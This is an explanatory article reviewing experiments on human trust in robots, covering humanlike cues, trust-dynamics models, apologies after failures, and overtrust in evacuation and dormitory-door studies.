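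Individual experiments in the meta-analysis by McKenna and colleagues also show mixed results. In a 2018 virtual reality study by George and colleagues, people trusted a partner that looked human about as much as one that looked like a robot (an effect of about 0.14 among 42 people). In a 2017 experiment by Stanton and Stevens, a humanoid robot worked with people on a visual task and either looked away or stared at them. Women trusted the staring robot less, by 0.55, although this estimate is imprecise because the comparison included only 25 women. Eye contact is a very humanlike cue, but more of it seems to have lowered these women's trust.

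What a robot says can matter more than how it looks. In a 2018 study by Sebo and colleagues, a robot assisted with a railway game and made either neutral or vulnerable comments. The vulnerable comments raised trust by 0.81, in a sample of 105. In a 2016 study by Martelaro and colleagues, people built circuits with a robot. The study found effects of 0.64 for vulnerability and 0.49 for expressiveness, but each comparison had only about 30 participants. Talking about its weaknesses doesn't make a robot better at its task. The remarks could still help people judge the robot if the weaknesses are real, but they mainly raise trust if a designer wrote them to be endearing.

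### Physical presence

Physical presence and humanlike appearance are separate features, but comparing a humanoid robot with a tablet changes both at once. In 2015, Mann and colleagues had either a small robot or a tablet deliver health instructions. People trusted the robot more, by 0.63, in a sample of 65. If the two devices gave the same instructions, the robot gained more trust without giving better advice. But the robot also had a face and could move, so its physical presence may not have been the cause.

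A 2016 driving-simulator experiment by Kraus and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of a robot's behaviour from that of its physical presence. Drivers could switch to automated driving, and an assistant took one of three forms: a voice alone, a small humanoid robot called NAO that behaved socially, or the same robot without the social behaviour. Compared with the voice alone, the social robot raised trust by 1.34 and the non-social robot by 0.30. If these estimates are accurate, the robot's behaviour mattered more than its presence in the car. But each comparison involved only about 11 people, so the non-social robot's true effect could be anything from a substantial loss of trust to a large gain.

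The experiment illustrates why such trust could be misplaced. A humanoid on the dashboard doesn't affect whether the car's software can detect a cyclist. But a driver who warms to the assistant may also trust the automated driving more, even though it may work exactly as it did with the voice alone.

Physical presence can also lower trust for good reason, since a robot arm can hit someone and a tablet can't. Studies in which the robot only gives advice or plays a game provide little evidence about whether people trust a robot not to hurt them, because participants are never at risk of injury.

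### Robots that converse through language models

Older talking robots mostly recited scripts or spoke words chosen by a hidden person. Language models, which generate text from patterns learned in large collections of writing, now let robots hold open-ended conversations on their own. Researchers can therefore study how a robot's way of speaking affects trust when no hidden person is correcting its mistakes.

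Heron and Lau (2026) ran such a study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, at Laurentian University in Canada in November and December 2025. Each of 29 participants spent about 25 minutes alone with Misty II, a small mobile social robot that operated autonomously, and played an investigator searching for a missing laboratory robot. In the first task, participants had five minutes to pick a culprit from 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. Misty had the answers, and participants couldn't succeed without them. In the second task, they had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from cryptic technical logs. Misty had neither the solution nor access to the logs, and could offer only general help with reasoning.

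For some participants, the robot followed a responsive policy. It offered help when it inferred that they were stuck or frustrated, encouraged them, and talked about working things out together. For the others, it followed a neutral policy, answering direct questions, giving basic guidance and, after a long silence, briefly saying that it was available. Afterwards, everyone filled in shortened versions of two trust questionnaires, and Heron and Lau converted the scores to scales from 0 to 100.

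The main analysis covered 24 people, 14 with the responsive robot and 10 with the neutral one. On a questionnaire designed for industrial robots, average trust was 67 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On Schaefer's percentage-based scale, the averages were 77 and 59 respectively. In statistical models that allowed for people's earlier attitudes to robots and their English, the differences were about 15 and 13 points. Overall task accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

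Heron and Lau conclude that the quality and tone of the interaction shaped trust more than success at the task did. They may be right, but the responsive robot was also more useful. When they coded the transcripts, they found helpful guidance in 84% of its turns and unhelpful contributions in 2%, compared with 68% and 8% for the neutral robot. In the task that required the robot, 9 of 14 people identified the culprit with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the neutral one, though this difference is too uncertain to rely on. People may have trusted the responsive robot more partly because it helped them more, so some of the added trust may have been deserved.

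The main analysis also excluded five participants because speech recognition failed in more than 60% of their exchanges, leaving little conversation to evaluate. When Heron and Lau included them, the estimated advantage fell to about 7 points on both questionnaires, and both intervals included zero. Excluding them makes sense for learning what responsiveness does when the robot can understand people. The larger sample is more relevant for predicting what would happen if a hospital installed such a robot, because the robot will have trouble understanding some patients there. Assignment to the two versions was not fully random, since replacements for people who missed their appointments took the next free slot. Heron and Lau describe the work as a pilot and call for larger studies.

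A more basic limit is that they did not test a version without a body. A chat window with the same responsive policy might have raised trust just as much, which would mean the robot's body contributed nothing to the increase.

Participants in this study had little reason to think about Misty's physical abilities, because the robot only had to talk, gesture and change its expression. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fluent speech makes people trust a robot to lift, grip or stop. There is a good argument that fluency shouldn't have that effect. Much of the software behind Misty's conversation ran on a separate computer, and an engineer could connect it to a robot with a worn gripper or failing brakes, which would then speak just as fluently.

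A robot's speech can still give people useful information about its body. If a hospital robot announces that its left wheel is slipping, based on a reading from a working sensor, the person walking beside it has learned something. The announcement is useful because it is based on the sensor, and it would be just as useful in a halting, mechanical voice. A language model could produce the same sentence fluently with no sensor behind it. In robots that use one neural network for both language and movement, good conversation might be modest evidence that the robot has understood an instruction, but it would still be poor evidence of how firmly the robot can hold a patient.

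An experimenter could test whether fluent speech makes people overestimate a robot's physical skill by varying the two separately. One robot would rarely drop boxes and another would often drop them, and each would speak fluently to one group of participants and clumsily to another. Before watching the robot work, each participant would estimate how many of the next 20 boxes it will drop. If people expected fewer drops from the fluent robots, the speech would be misleading them, and the experimenter could measure by how much.

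### The person

The measured effects of personality, experience and culture on trust in robots are small or uncertain, though these factors are often discussed. In the 2011 meta-analysis, the correlation between human factors and trust was 0.09. The experimental average was −0.02, based on two studies with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. To produce that average, the second study must have received only about 3% of the weight, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Even if the figures are right, two studies are too few to show that people's characteristics don't matter. Hancock and colleagues made the same point and asked for more research on training, workload, self-confidence and attitudes to robots.

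The update to that work, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2020), kept the division into human, robot and contextual causes and found statistically significant factors in all three. This weakens the earlier impression that human factors have no influence. Their influence may still be small, because even a very small effect can be statistically significant if enough people take part.

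Heron and Lau's results on attitudes are similarly modest. In their main model, people who started with more negative attitudes to robots trusted Misty less, but a simple correlation across all 29 participants was not reliable. People who preferred effortful thinking tended to reason aloud more during the tasks, but not to trust Misty more.

Their failed conversations suggest that a robot's ability can also depend on who is using it. A robot that recognises one user's accent well and another's badly is less capable for the second user. In a survey, a difference in trust between the two would look like an individual or cultural difference, although both people might be judging the robot correctly.

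There is little evidence on how culture itself affects trust in robots, a gap Hancock and colleagues noted in 2011. McKenna and colleagues speculate that Western trust in banks might help explain how people treat robots in financial games, but they have no data on this and suggest it only as an idea for a cross-cultural experiment. Children need separate study. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) distinguish between trusting a robot socially and trusting its competence, much as Law and Scheutz do.

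### The situation

The 2011 estimates of the environment's link to trust were a correlation of 0.11 and an experimental effect of 0.47. There were too few studies to separate the effects of the task from those of the team, so a manager can't use the second figure to decide which of the two to change.

In experiments, what people hear about a machine beforehand affects how much they trust it. In a 2018 study by Hafızoğlu and Sen, 100 people played an economic game with an automated partner that had either a good or a bad reputation, and the good reputation raised trust by 0.50. Reputation can help new users calibrate their trust when it reflects a long record they could not have observed. It can also become outdated, for example after an engineer has repaired the fault that caused it.

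Hancock and colleagues describe two military cases in which soldiers trusted remote-operated robots very differently, despite similar danger. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for the wounded. An armed robot called SWORD went to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to work safely. The soldiers' affection for Talon followed good work at bomb disposal, though medals don't measure reliability. The refusal to use SWORD may also have matched how reliable it was. If a designer had raised soldiers' trust in SWORD with a friendlier name or a better voice, without fixing the malfunctions, they would have been in more danger.

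## How does trust change as a robot succeeds, fails and apologises?

Many of the studies behind those effect sizes measured trust only once. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly, as they see more of the robot's successes and failures, to track how trust builds, falls after a failure and recovers.

### A month of good experience

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine they were on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. The study used videos and a script instead of a real robot. Each day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle, which came with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. The cat died if the participant went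 into the jungle on those days.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average control calls in the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust rose fastest in the first week and then more slowly, while the number of checks fell. 64 of the 110 cats died.

Before the trip, participants had also watched a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly, and had read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. Trust at first averaged 6.5 after the good video and 3.5 after the bad one. A week later the gap had narrowed, with averages of 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews made a smaller difference, 5.3 against 4.7, which had disappeared by the end of the first week. After the robot failed, people who had read the enthusiastic reviews trusted it less than those who had read the disappointed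 ones, perhaps because they felt more let down.

Neither the video nor the reviews had a reliable effect on how often people checked. Cats died in 64% of cases after the good demonstration and 52% after the bad one, a gap that chance could explain. But if the groups were about equal in size, the true gap could be anything from about −6 to +30 points, so a bad demonstration could still save some cats. The comparison was also uneven, since it set one short video against weeks of daily use, and it is reasonable to give the longer record more weight.

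Ullrich and colleagues count the decision to skip the check as overtrust. They concede that the design might seem unfair, because almost anyone would trust a robot that had worked for so long. But participants didn't need to judge the robot's reliability to protect the cat. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every second day, or three or four calls a week, would have been enough. By the third week, the average had dropped to 2.3 calls. Someone can think a robot is excellent and still check it as often as the potential harm from a failure warrants.

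Participants who went into the jungle did not see whether the robot had fed the cat. On average they checked about 8 of the first 21 feedings, yet their trust rose as if hearing of no failures meant the robot had succeeded. The danger was imaginary, which may have made people more careless than they would be with a real pet. Pet owners lost slightly fewer cats than other participants (51% against 63%), but this difference could be due to chance.

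### Trust as a running count

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) use a short formula to describe how trust changes as a robot succeeds and fails. They designed it to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises as people gain experience.

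They represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Roughly speaking, α adds up good experience with the robot and β adds up bad experience. The model's prediction is the mean of the curve:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each time the robot succeeds, α grows by a fixed amount, the success weight, and each time it fails, β grows by the failure weight. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before seeing the robot do anything, and the larger they are, the more slowly trust changes.

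Suppose a packer starts with α = β = 2 and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3. These values are invented.

| What has happened | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Then one failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Then 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

In this model, one failure after ten successes undoes much of the trust they built, and the robot needs 18 more successes to restore it. The number needed is the failure weight divided by the success weight, multiplied by α/β just before the failure, which here is 3 × 6. If the robot had failed on its first attempt, when α and β were equal, three successes would have been enough. A longer run of successes makes trust fall less after a failure but take longer to recover fully. After 100 successes in a row, a failure would lower trust only from 0.98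 to 0.95, but returning to 0.98 would take 153 more successes.

The formula also predicts that if the robot succeeds 90% of the time, the packer's trust will settle at 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3), or 0.75. It would settle at 0.90 only if she gave successes and failures equal weight. If her trust is meant to estimate the robot's success rate, it is too low, and more experience won't correct it. But she may weight failures heavily because they do more harm than successes do good. In that case her trust reflects the harm failures do as well as how often they happen, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.90 is not an error.

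Guo and Yang tested the model on data from a 2017 experiment by Yang and colleagues. Thirty-nine people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while the drones' detection system flagged possible threats in camera images. The system was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model estimated each person's trust from the histories of the other 38, the person's own ratings in the first ten trials and one in every ten of their later ratings. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

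That is fairly accurate, though the comparison somewhat favours the model. Guo and Yang altered the older models so that none of the three used the operator's behaviour, such as interventions. They also did not compare their model with the simplest alternative, which is to guess that trust stays where the person last reported it. That guess might have done well, since most participants' trust settled after the early trials. The model's error fell to 0.059 when it received a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25, which means much of its accuracy depends on asking people again.

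The model also doesn't fit everyone. Most participants behaved roughly as it predicts, but some, whom Guo and Yang call oscillators, gave trust ratings that kept rising and falling. Four people almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. If a robot adjusted its behaviour to predicted trust, the predictions for these people would be wrong for long stretches.

The formula leaves out several things that plausibly matter. A dropped box and a dropped patient add the same failure weight. Because the formula counts only totals, three failures in the first week lower the final prediction exactly as much as three in the last. An apology has no effect. The formula also assumes that the person sees each outcome at once, which the safari travellers did not, and that the robot's ability stays constant. If a software update changed a robot's error rate, a packer whose trust followed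 this formula would still judge the robot largely by its old record.

The formula also leaves out what colleagues say about a robot. *TIP* (2023) models trust in teams of several people and several robots. It is inspired by online marketplaces, where buyers can learn a seller's record without having dealt with that seller. How much weight people give to such reports is uncertain. In the cat study, strangers' reviews had lost their influence within a week.

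### When and why the robot fails

A recency effect means that recent failures affect trust more than equally bad earlier ones. In the cat study, trust fell from 7.8 to 3.4 after three failures at the end of a nearly perfect month. The fall could reflect a recency effect, but it could equally reflect how bad the outcome was or the fact that the failures came in a row. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group experienced the same failures in the first week.

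Guo and Yang's results are slight evidence against a strong recency effect, since a model that ignores order predicted most people's ratings fairly well. However, the model received a new rating every ten trials, which would have corrected some of the errors that a recency effect caused. A proper test would give two groups the same failures, early for one and late for the other, and measure trust after every trial, because people asked only at the end have had more time to recover from an early failure than from a late one.

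Trust recovers when a robot goes back to working well. In two driving-simulator experiments that Kraus and colleagues published in 2020, trust in a simulated automated car rose over the first interactions, dipped after a malfunction and returned during further driving without errors. In the first experiment, trust also dipped after the car asked the driver to take over. Such a request may mean the car has correctly detected a situation it can't handle, so trust may dip even when nothing has failed. In the second experiment, drivers who had received clear information about the system beforehand showed no dip after the malfunction.

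The reason for a failure can matter as much as its timing. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), sent 44 students on two simulated military missions each. A partner led the way and warned of explosives. Half of the students followed a virtual four-legged robot and the rest followed a virtual soldier, both controlled by an experimenter in the next room. During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm. In one mission, the partner later said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, despite knowing that this put the student in danger.

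The students rated their partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity from 1 to 5.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
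| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The students thought almost as well of the partner's intentions as before when it admitted an error, but when it explained its choice, they thought worse of its benevolence than they had just after the explosion. Their view of its ability recovered only partly in both cases. Kox and colleagues had expected explaining the choice to improve that view more, since it implied a plan rather than a defect, but on average it did not.

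The study found no difference between robot and human partners, but with 22 people in each group it could have missed a modest one. The human partner was also a computer-game soldier, which students rated as only somewhat more humanlike than the robot (2.7 against 2.2 out of 5). Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery in perceived ability may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion.

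The lower rating after the choice explanation was probably sensible, because the students had learned that their partner would put speed ahead of their safety, and it might do so again. A weak sensor is just as dangerous on the next path, but the students seem to have forgiven it more easily.

Experimenters can say less about how the severity of a failure affects trust, because they can't let a robot seriously injure someone. They use substitutes such as harmless explosions and imaginary cats. They can more easily vary the kind of mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes research in which failures of a robot's logic often damaged trust more than other failures.

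A robot's manner may also affect how much trust it loses when it makes mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, published in *Science Robotics* in July. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator ran from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with one group, and said the same words to the other group without moving. The men chatted with it, chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and the robot argued for other choices. In the third session it began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical reasons.

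Trust ratings fell sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. According to the abstract, errors disproportionately damage trust in expressive robots, but Drexel's account suggests more narrowly that the loss of trust affected what people did only when the robot was expressive. The expressive robot's errors also came with more activity in brain areas used for social reasoning. Oxytocin, a hormone usually linked to bonding, rose when the robot erred, and higher levels were associated with lower trust, most strongly when the robot was expressive. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as a warning response to broken social rules.

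The fall in trust and influence after the errors is the firmest result. The chain from brain activity through hormones to decisions is less certain because it comes from exploratory analyses of correlations. The errors always came last in the main sequence, so fatigue or boredom after two long sessions could have added to their effect. However, further analyses with a varied order gave small support for the same pattern. All the participants were men, and their tasks with Pepper involved no danger. It was also reasonable for them to listen less to a robot that was talking nonsense. If the expressive version lost influence more readily once it became unreliable, that could help people calibrate their trust.

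### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

After a failure, a robot can apologise, explain, deny responsibility or promise to do better. An apology is meant to invite forgiveness, an explanation to give the person information, a denial to move the blame elsewhere, and a promise to change what the person expects next time. Real apologies often combine several of these. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022) lists six possible parts of an apology, including an expression of regret, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness.

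In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a real four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted bricks in storage in the other. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. These percentages measure the effect of the apology only if trust would otherwise have stayed at its level after the failure. Most of the recovery was in items about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered partially. This is reassuring, because an apology is better evidence of how a robot communicates than of how well it does its task.

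Researchers disagree about which repair works best, including whether the robot should blame itself. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who found that after failures of competence, accepting blame in an apology restored more trust than pointing to an outside cause. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which a robot departed from a person's instructions and then explained why. In that study, however, blaming outside factors restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. The two results may be compatible, since people might want a robot to own up to a mistake but prefer to hear that something outside it forced it to disobey. The studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

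Denials have an equally mixed record. Kox and colleagues note that some experiments favour denial after breaches of integrity and apology after failures of ability, while others have found the reverse. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes some work in which denying responsibility did worse than saying nothing. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that timing, repetition, the type and severity of the failure, and how humanlike the robot is could explain the differing results. Because so many conditions may matter and most of the experiments are small, a designer can't expect a repair strategy chosen from the literature to work in a new setting.

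The timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust also seems to matter. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated evacuation involving a robot that had already let people down. More people followed it out of the building when it tried to repair trust during the evacuation than when it tried after letting them down.

### Repeated failures

An apology may be believable after a robot's first mistake, but it becomes less so if the robot keeps making the mistake. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that erred three times and responded each time with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. After the third error, none of the four responses had fully restored how trustworthy people found the robot. *When Robots Say No* cautions that the errors may have come too close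 together for trust to recover between them.

*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a larger experiment by the same two researchers, with a partly different result. They recruited 400 people online to check boxes that a scripted robot picked in a virtual warehouse. For four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten. After each error, one group heard an apology, another a denial, a third a promise and the fourth nothing. The fifth group's robot made no errors. Before the task, participants answered questions about whether the robot could have conscious experiences such as pain or joy.

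The effect of an apology depended on how much conscious experience people attributed to the robot. For each extra point on the consciousness questionnaire, the change in trust after an error was 0.44 points more favourable among people who heard an apology and 0.15 points more favourable among people who heard nothing. The figure was 0.32 for denials, which was not reliably different from the figure for silence, and about zero for promises. Esterwood and Robert report that apologies and denials kept working after several errors among people who attributed a lot of conscious experience to the robot. This contradicts earlier findings that attempts to repair trust become less effective with repetition. But the study measured beliefs about consciousness without experimentally changing them, so people who hold such beliefs may simply be more forgiving. The evidence on denials is also too weak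 to base a design on.

A promise carries an extra risk because the robot can break it. The warehouse robot promised to get the right box next time, then picked another wrong one three boxes later. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust drops more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. A robot with a steady error rate of 30% is likely to break a promise to do better and disappoint people again.

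The warehouse robot never improved, so people who withheld their full trust after its third error were judging it correctly. Esterwood worries that people will refuse to give a robot another chance even after it improves, which would waste the improvement. That can happen, but the warehouse result supports his advice that a robot should master a task before trying to win back trust. It gives less reason to look for more persuasive apologies.

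### Does repair restore calibration or only trust?

Experiments on trust repair usually count it as a success when trust goes back up. But raising trust, by repair or any other means, improves calibration only when the person trusts the robot less than its ability warrants. If a packer overtrusted the inspection arm, she learns something useful when it misses a cracked casting, and an apology that restores her old belief does harm. If she had judged the arm correctly and the miss made her far too wary, the same apology could bring her trust closer to the arm's ability.

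A repair can restore too much trust. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, describes an experiment by Hamacher and colleagues in which a robot that failed, apologised and tried to make amends received similar trust ratings to one that had not failed. If the first robot was still more likely to fail, people's trust no longer reflected that difference. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective repair can lead people to trust a robot that can't do any better, with physical as well as psychological risks. They also recognise that designers might deceive people by encouraging them to believe that a robot has feelings, the belief that seemed to make apologies work.

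After a failure, a robot can help people calibrate their trust by saying something true that bears on its future performance. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives sample statements for a robot that has delivered something to the wrong room. In the short explanation, the robot says it mixed up the room numbers. In the long one, it says that a smudge on its cameras confused the system and that a staff member has since cleaned the lens. In the third statement, it apologises and promises that the mistake won't happen again. Only the long explanation includes a cause that someone could check and a repair that would make the same failure less likely. When the robot promises the same improvement, it gives no reason to expect it.

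A false explanation of a robot's mistake is worse than no explanation. In Esterwood and Robert's denial condition, the robot said it had picked the correct box when it hadn't, so anyone who believed it would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

An experiment could test whether trust repair restores calibration by varying the explanation and the robot's condition separately. All the robots would fail in the same way, a technician would fix half of them, and each robot would then say truthfully whether it had been fixed. If these statements helped calibration, people would rely on the fixed robots again and keep checking the others. An apology without that information should leave people trusting both groups equally, so it could raise trust but not improve calibration.

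Scripted experiments also assume that the robot has detected its failure. Heron and Lau point out that researchers have rarely examined trust when robots interact fully autonomously. An autonomous robot has to detect a failure before it can apologise, and find the cause before it can explain what happened. For example, an inspection arm that classifies a cracked casting as sound has no record of an error, so it will not apologise until somebody else finds the crack.

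## When do people follow a robot that is wrong, or reject one that is right?

Trust ratings usually fall after a robot makes a mistake, but some people keep following it. In the main part of the best-known experiment on this, all the participants kept following the robot after it made a mistake.

### A fire alarm at Georgia Tech

Paul Robinette and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant first followed a robot to a meeting room and could see how well it navigated. The robot guided half of the 26 participants badly. According to the university's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which on some trips led people into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice.

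While participants sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

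Only 13 of the participants had seen the robot navigate badly, so the true share of people who would follow such a robot could be as low as about 75%. Following it may also not have been a mistake, because the smoke was in the corridor they would have had to walk back through and the robot was pointing to a real exit. A robot that can't find a meeting room may still have correct directions to the exits. According to Georgia Tech's account, people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit and head for the entrance they know, a habit that a guide robot could correct.

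The researchers then tried other kinds of failure with a few more people, and some of these are clearer tests. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it made its mistake during the emergency itself, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Even then, most people did not leave safely by the way they had come in. This group includes people who stood and waited beside the robot, so the result does not show that most people went into the dark room.

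Robinette told R&D World that, of 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit. If the 42 include the 26 in the main experiment, then 11 of the other 16 followed the robot. Those 16 were spread over several kinds of failure, so there were too few to give a reliable rate for any one kind. The results do suggest that obvious errors during the emergency might make people stop following the robot, since according to Georgia Tech, participants questioned it only when it made such errors.

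### The same kind of robot on a screen

The result surprised the researchers because they had already run simulations in which many people stopped following a robot after a single failure. In all of these simulations, people recruited online moved through a virtual building with a scripted robot.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a robot led participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a sign pointed to another exit about the same distance away.

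In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants chose whether to have a robot guide in a maze, then chose again for a second maze. The robot either went straight to the exit, took a long way round or stopped in a corner with no exit. In one experiment, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus for leaving quickly. In the other, the screen announced an emergency and they "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

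| Simulation | Followed or chose the robot after good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Office fire | 71% of 56 people | 24% of 58 |
| Maze with a bonus | 83% of 30 | 70% of 60 |
| Maze with an emergency | 97% of 30 | about half of 60 |

The office fire was the only scenario in which most people abandoned the robot after it failed. There, they could easily follow an exit sign instead. Participants had also just been asked whether the robot had guided them well, which may have kept its detour in their minds. In the mazes, the alternative was to search alone, and some people who went back to a failed robot said its help was better than none.

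In the maze with a bonus, 70% of people chose the failed robot again, but only 40% said they trusted it. Curiosity explains part of the gap, since 15 of the 42 people who went back to a failed robot in that experiment gave it as their reason, as did 13 of about 30 in the emergency version. Acting on curiosity risks little in a computer game, so these figures probably overstate how many people would give a failed robot a second chance in a real fire.

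People also kept following because they had not noticed the failure. In pilot tests by Robinette and colleagues, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched the whole maze except where the exit was. Others did not realise anything was wrong when a robot repeatedly bumped into a wall. The researchers dropped these failures from the main experiments because people took so long to recognise them. The published results therefore describe how people react to failures that are fairly easy to see.

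### Urgency, the robot's role and the experimenters

Researchers at Georgia Tech suggest that the robot in the smoke may have become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Time pressure alone doesn't explain the result, because the office simulation had a countdown and most people still abandoned the robot that had taken a detour. In the mazes, people seemed less willing to go back to a failed robot when they imagined their lives were at risk than when their bonus was. Fewer people also chose the robot in the first place when imagining a threat to life, 70% compared with 85%, and many explained that they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

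But a countdown on a home computer is a weak imitation of an alarm and a corridor full of smoke. Unlike the simulations, the building study also had a physically present robot, mostly student participants, and researchers nearby. To isolate the effect of urgency, an experimenter would have to run the study in the same building with and without the smoke.

People may also follow a robot because of its apparent role. Several participants in the smoke said they followed the robot partly because it had a large, lit sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot". The robot in the office simulation carried similar signs, however, so a label alone isn't enough to keep people following a robot they have seen fail. A label may matter more when people have no time to think about what they saw earlier, or when the robot is the only thing they can see clearly.

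Participants may also have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot. They had volunteered for a university study and been asked to follow the robot, and they could reasonably assume that the university would not let them be harmed. If so, they took little risk in following it, and the result is weak evidence of how people would behave in an apartment block fire. Obedience to the experimenters is a less convincing explanation for people who followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, but they might have reasoned that nobody would leave a dangerous machine switched on.

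Although Wagner was one of the experimenters, he accepts part of this objection in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021). He argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results predict how people behave in an emergency, and that they need to test real robots in realistic conditions. Outside his own group's work, he knew of only one evacuation experiment that had used a physical robot with human participants. In that experiment, which Boukas and colleagues published in 2015, about 12% of the evacuees followed the robot's guidance.

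Boukas and colleagues tested whether a robot could speed up the movement of a crowd, not whether people would follow a robot that had failed, so the 12% doesn't refute the earlier result. It does show how much the setting can matter. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. Someone who opens a door and sees only a robot has nobody else to follow. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) study the opposite problem to overtrust, comparing ways for a robot to evacuate people who don't fully comply because they are panicking or have other priorities.

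### A robot at the dormitory door

A field experiment avoids some of these difficulties because people don't know they are in a study. In March 2016, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator controlled it remotely and chose its phrases from a list. It asked people who approached to let it in. The robot was plain in some trials, while in others it carried a box of cookies with the branding of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. For comparison, the plain robot sometimes stood inside and asked people to let it out.

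| | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Even allowing for the small numbers, the delivery disguise probably raised the share of people on their own who let the robot in by at least 30 percentage points. There was no emergency, and nobody had asked these people to follow the robot's instructions, so a robot's apparent role can influence people without urgency or a visible experimenter. The disguise changed the robot's look, words and cargo at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them persuaded people.

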